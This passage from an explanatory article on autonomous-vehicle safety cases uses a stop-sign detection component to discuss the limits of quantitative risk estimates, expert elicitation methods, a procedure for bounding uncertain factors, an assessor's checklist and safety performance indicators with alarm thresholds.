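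A claim that something "rarely" happens is also hard to refute, like the claim that staff checked the labels with care. If fleet records later show that 1 stop sign in 300 is outside the scope, the developer can still call that rare, and nobody has to act. The same records would disprove a claim of "at most 1 in 2,000".

### How numbers mislead

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had serious concerns about these seals at low temperatures but expressed them in words. Management relied on numerical risk estimates that, in Bloomfield and Rushby's account, understated the uncertainty. Practitioners told Diemert and colleagues they worried that people trust a risk estimate more when it is a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a commentary on forecasts of disaster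 from AI, raises the same concern.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) give the most detailed criticism of such estimates in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*. They looked for evidence that quantitative risk assessment gives accurate results and found strong evidence that it doesn't. In several European exercises, teams given the same data about a chemical plant estimated how likely a gas release was to kill members of the public. Their answers often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million.

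The teams could choose their own methods, which explains part of the spread, and they were estimating rare accidents in a whole plant. Two teams that build a fault tree for the whole car might differ by a factor of 1,000, while two people who recheck the same 9,200 stop-sign images won't. The target of 0.002 is therefore probably less certain than the test result that engineers compare with it.

Quantifying factors can also draw attention towards whatever is easy to measure. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, cite evidence that experts tend to build a problem around existing data and leave out factors that are hard to quantify. A team might spend months refining the miss rate without checking whether a new windscreen supplier tints the glass. Rae and colleagues often saw assessments that left out software, human error or maintenance. They also cite a review of the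 few cases in which someone could compare estimates with actual accidents. In those cases, the accidents had causes that the analysts hadn't quantified.

Estimates may also be biased towards the answer people need. A committee that reviewed an American reactor safety study of 1975 found "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". The stop-sign calculation deserves some suspicion for the same reason. It gave 195 unflagged misses per 100,000 signs, just under the limit of 200, and would have exceeded that limit if the experts had put the out-of-scope share at 0.0006 instead of 0.0005. A simple protection is to collect expert estimates before anyone knows how much room the test result leaves under the limit.

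People tend to forget the conditions attached to a number. Rae and colleagues describe an analyst who reports that the risk is 1 in 100 million per year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct. The audience may remember only the number.

They believe that numerical assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they found no controlled study that had tested this. They don't conclude that engineers should go back to verbal assessments, since those probably have many of the same flaws.

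One of their examples shows how even a bad number can help expose a mistake. Analysts had estimated the probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed at 10⁻⁷², because they assumed that its twelve bolts would fail independently. (A probability of one in a million per bolt gives this result.) A reviewer can see immediately that the figure is absurd. If the analysts had written only that twelve bolts made failure extremely unlikely, the same mistake could easily have gone unnoticed.

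### How far to trust expert estimates

Where records are insufficient, someone has to estimate. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only for well-understood, local causal mechanisms. People learn to estimate well through feedback, and experts on rare accidents get almost none. Even insurance underwriters, who worked with mortality data, were only slightly better than other people at estimating mortality risks.

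A traffic official can probably estimate how long it takes to replace a city's stop signs, but has no particular advantage in estimating how many will differ from the stop-sign component's test images in five years.

Researchers can test experts by asking them questions from their own field to which the researchers know, or will soon know, the answers. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports on 33 such studies. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning roughly that the true values fell within their stated ranges about as often as they should have.

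Groups can do better, depending on how their answers are combined. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They set each expert's weight from performance on most of the questions and checked the combined estimate on the rest. Weighting by performance gave a better overall score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

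However, that score rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weighting was less statistically accurate than equal weighting on questions not used to set the weights. The loss of accuracy was modest in the 2020 data, but in a safety case it is more important for a bound to hold than for the range to be narrow, so equal weights may be the safer choice.

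A more serious mistake is to average the ends of the experts' ranges. Suppose one expert puts the out-of-scope share between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and another between 0.002 and 0.003. Averaging the ends gives a range of 0.00105 to 0.0016, which lies outside both experts' ranges and appears to leave room for the test. If the developer instead combines the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, nearly half of the probability lies above the whole target of 0.002.

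Asking for ranges also improves the best guess. In the analysis by Cooke and colleagues, averaging the experts' middle estimates typically gave 1.46 times the error of an equal-weight combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times the error of a performance-weighted one. (They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 corresponds to about 39%.) In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to 200.

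Rae and Alexander add that interviewers should ask for the lower and upper limits before the best guess, because people adjust too little from the first figure they name. They found no evidence that elaborate methods such as neural networks combine opinions better than simple ones. No method of averaging helps if all the experts are wrong in the same direction.

Critics of these tests argue that the questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, which may not carry over to the real question. Cooke and colleagues showed that differences between experts are too consistent to be luck, but their evidence also comes from test questions. The studies averaged about 12 questions each and typically scored ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time, so they offer no support for an expert's bound at 99.99% confidence.

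### Three questions about each factor

The following procedure is a synthesis of this evidence. It isn't an established method, and nobody has tried it on a real safety case.

The choice of treatment depends first on whether there is a population to sample. Someone can count labels, journeys and hours of darkness, but not sign designs that don't exist yet. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a scale of uncertainty that supports this distinction. Subjective probabilities may still be useful where the evidence is merely incomplete. Where people can't assume any knowledge of how the outcomes arise, they can't produce reliable numbers and have to depend largely on qualitative judgement.

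Second, would the worst plausible value use up a material share of the target? A tenth of the target, or 0.0002 for the stop-sign component, is a convenient but arbitrary dividing line. Ten factors just below it would together use up nearly the whole target, so the developer needs to set aside part of the target as a joint allowance for all the factors described only in words.

Third, can anyone observe the factor while the car is in use?

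| Population to sample? | Worst plausible share of the target | Observable in use? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A tenth or more | Yes or no | Model it |
| No | A tenth or more | Yes or no | Enter a pessimistic bound |
| Yes or no | Less than a tenth | Yes | Keep it in words, with a limit and a trigger |
| Yes or no | Less than a tenth | No | Enter a pessimistic bound |

If a factor's worst plausible value exceeds the whole target, entering that value as a bound makes the claim impossible to support. The developer then has to reduce the value, for example by narrowing the scope or adding a check, and ask the questions again.

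Adding a numerical limit and a review trigger makes a verbal statement testable. For example, the safety case could replace "drivers rarely meet stop signs in fog" with "drivers meet at most one stop sign in 20,000 in fog", and require a named person to review the claim if fleet records show a higher rate. The joint allowance covers the 1 in 20,000. If nobody can observe a factor, its bound should have an expiry date instead of a trigger, because no measurement will show that the bound has become too low.

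### Applying the questions to the stop-sign component

Label errors are the easiest case, because the developer already has every label. A rate of 0.001 would take up half the target, so the developer should model them by rechecking a random sample. Nobody can observe label errors on the road, but they don't change after the test unless someone edits the dataset. Mistakes that the recheckers also miss are harder to sample and may need a pessimistic bound.

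Border crossings are almost as easy to count, from records of past journeys. In the example, 0.00025 of all stop-sign encounters happen abroad. Under the worst-case rule that is an eighth of the target, so border crossings need a term in the model. If a GPS check catches 99% of these encounters, the rest amount to about 0.1% of the target, and a sentence stating a limit and a trigger is enough for an average car. That sentence isn't enough for a commuter who meets 5% of their stop signs abroad, because even with the check, 0.0005 of that car's encounters are abroad and undetected, which is a quarter of the target.

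In the example, small changes to signs and streets add 0.00025 a year. Past updates give some idea of the rate, but nobody can sample future changes, so their effect needs a pessimistic bound that rises each year.

A complete redesign of the stop sign would be far worse. If the authorities replaced all the signs at a steady pace over ten years, the new design's share of stop signs would reach a tenth of the target within a day. After a month it would be 1 in 120, more than four times the target. A trigger based on cars meeting the new signs would therefore come too late. But the authorities would normally announce a new design well before putting it up. The safety case can still treat a redesign in words if the announcement is the trigger and the developer commits to retesting or withdrawing the component before the first new sign appears.

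Night driving needs a full model. Raising the share of encounters at night from 10% to 30% adds 0.0018 to the failure probability, nine-tenths of the target, and that share is easy to measure. Assuming that all driving happens at night would give an upper bound of 0.01, which would rule out the component for every fleet, including those that hardly drive after dark.

### A checklist for the assessor

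Rae and colleagues rank flaws in risk assessments by how much damage they do. An incomplete record comes first, because a reviewer who can't reconstruct a calculation can't judge the rest of it. The checks below follow the same order, so an assessor who gets no answer to the first can stop there.

1. Where does each number come from? The safety case should mark every figure as a count, an expert estimate or an assumption, with its date and the version of the component. For expert estimates, the assessor should see each person's answer and ask whether they knew how much of the target was left.
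2. Which terms are zero? The assessor can write out the full formula and look for missing terms, then ask drivers and maintenance staff about causes that have no term at all. The tinted windscreen would probably come up here.
3. Which figures does the calculation multiply, and what shows that they are independent? In a study of 609 reports on aircraft accidents and incidents, cited by Rae and colleagues, 11% definitely involved a single cause behind several failures.
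4. How far can each number move before the claim fails? In the calculation that gave 195 misses, the claim fails if label errors rise by 5%, the miss rate by 7% or the out-of-scope share by 19%. The small margin for label errors matters most if they come from a rough estimate.
5. Does the result agree with experience? Forty years without an accident say almost nothing about a reactor whose predicted accident rate is one in a million years. A component is easier to check. At the limit of 0.002, a fleet that meets 10,000 stop signs a day would have about 20 unflagged misses a day, and engineers could find most of them by comparing the component's reports with a map.

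The fifth check is also why the criticism of risk assessment applies less strongly to a component than to a whole car. A week of fleet data can show that a component's miss rate is badly wrong, whereas nobody can wait for enough deaths to test a figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole car.

### Keeping the estimates current

Rae and colleagues examined nine published reviews of risk assessments. In six of them, reviewers complained that the assessors hadn't planned to check their estimates and assumptions against observations. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold is evidence that the claim attached to it is false. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues used these indicators to update confidence scores.

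Lagging indicators count bad outcomes, such as accidents or system failures. Leading indicators measure something that changes earlier, such as how often the component's output has low confidence. The share of a fleet's stop sign encounters that happen at night is a leading indicator for missed signs.

Suppose the safety case assumes that 10% of stop signs are encountered at night, and the claim fails if that share exceeds about 11.1%. An alarm threshold of 11.1% would give no advance warning, and one of 10.1% would cause frequent false alarms. A threshold of 10.5% is a reasonable compromise if each measurement covers 20,000 stop signs. The alarm sounds when at least 2,100 of them are encountered at night. If the true share is 10%, chance alone triggers the alarm in about 1 measurement in 100. If the true share has reached 11.1%, the alarm fails to sound in about 3 measurements in 1,000.

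Counting missed signs would be far less sensitive than counting night encounters. If the night share rises from 10% to 11.1%, the expected number of night encounters in 20,000 rises from 2,000 to about 2,220. Expected misses rise only from 38 to 40, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

The calculation treats every encounter as independent, which is too optimistic for delivery vans. If each van encounters ten signs a day and works either a day shift or a night shift, its ten encounters count as one. A measurement of 20,000 signs would then give a false alarm more than a fifth of the time. Measuring 200,000 signs would return the error rates to roughly their original values, but would take a fleet of 1,000 vans 20 days instead of two.

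Seasonal variation causes a different problem. A fleet may average 10% over the year but reach 20% in December, so the claim would be false for that month. The developer has to decide whether the claim covers the yearly average or every month, and set the indicator to match. Every month seems the better choice for a safety claim, because a low rate in June doesn't reduce the risk at junctions in December.

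The safety case should also state what happens when the alarm sounds. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues mention increasing human oversight and excluding certain situations as possible responses, and they suggest acting only if a change persists, so that the fleet doesn't switch back and forth. For the vans, the operator could limit night deliveries until the developer has improved the component's night miss rate and tested it again. Waiting for a second measurement would reduce false alarms, but the vans would drive for another 20 days under a claim that may already be false.
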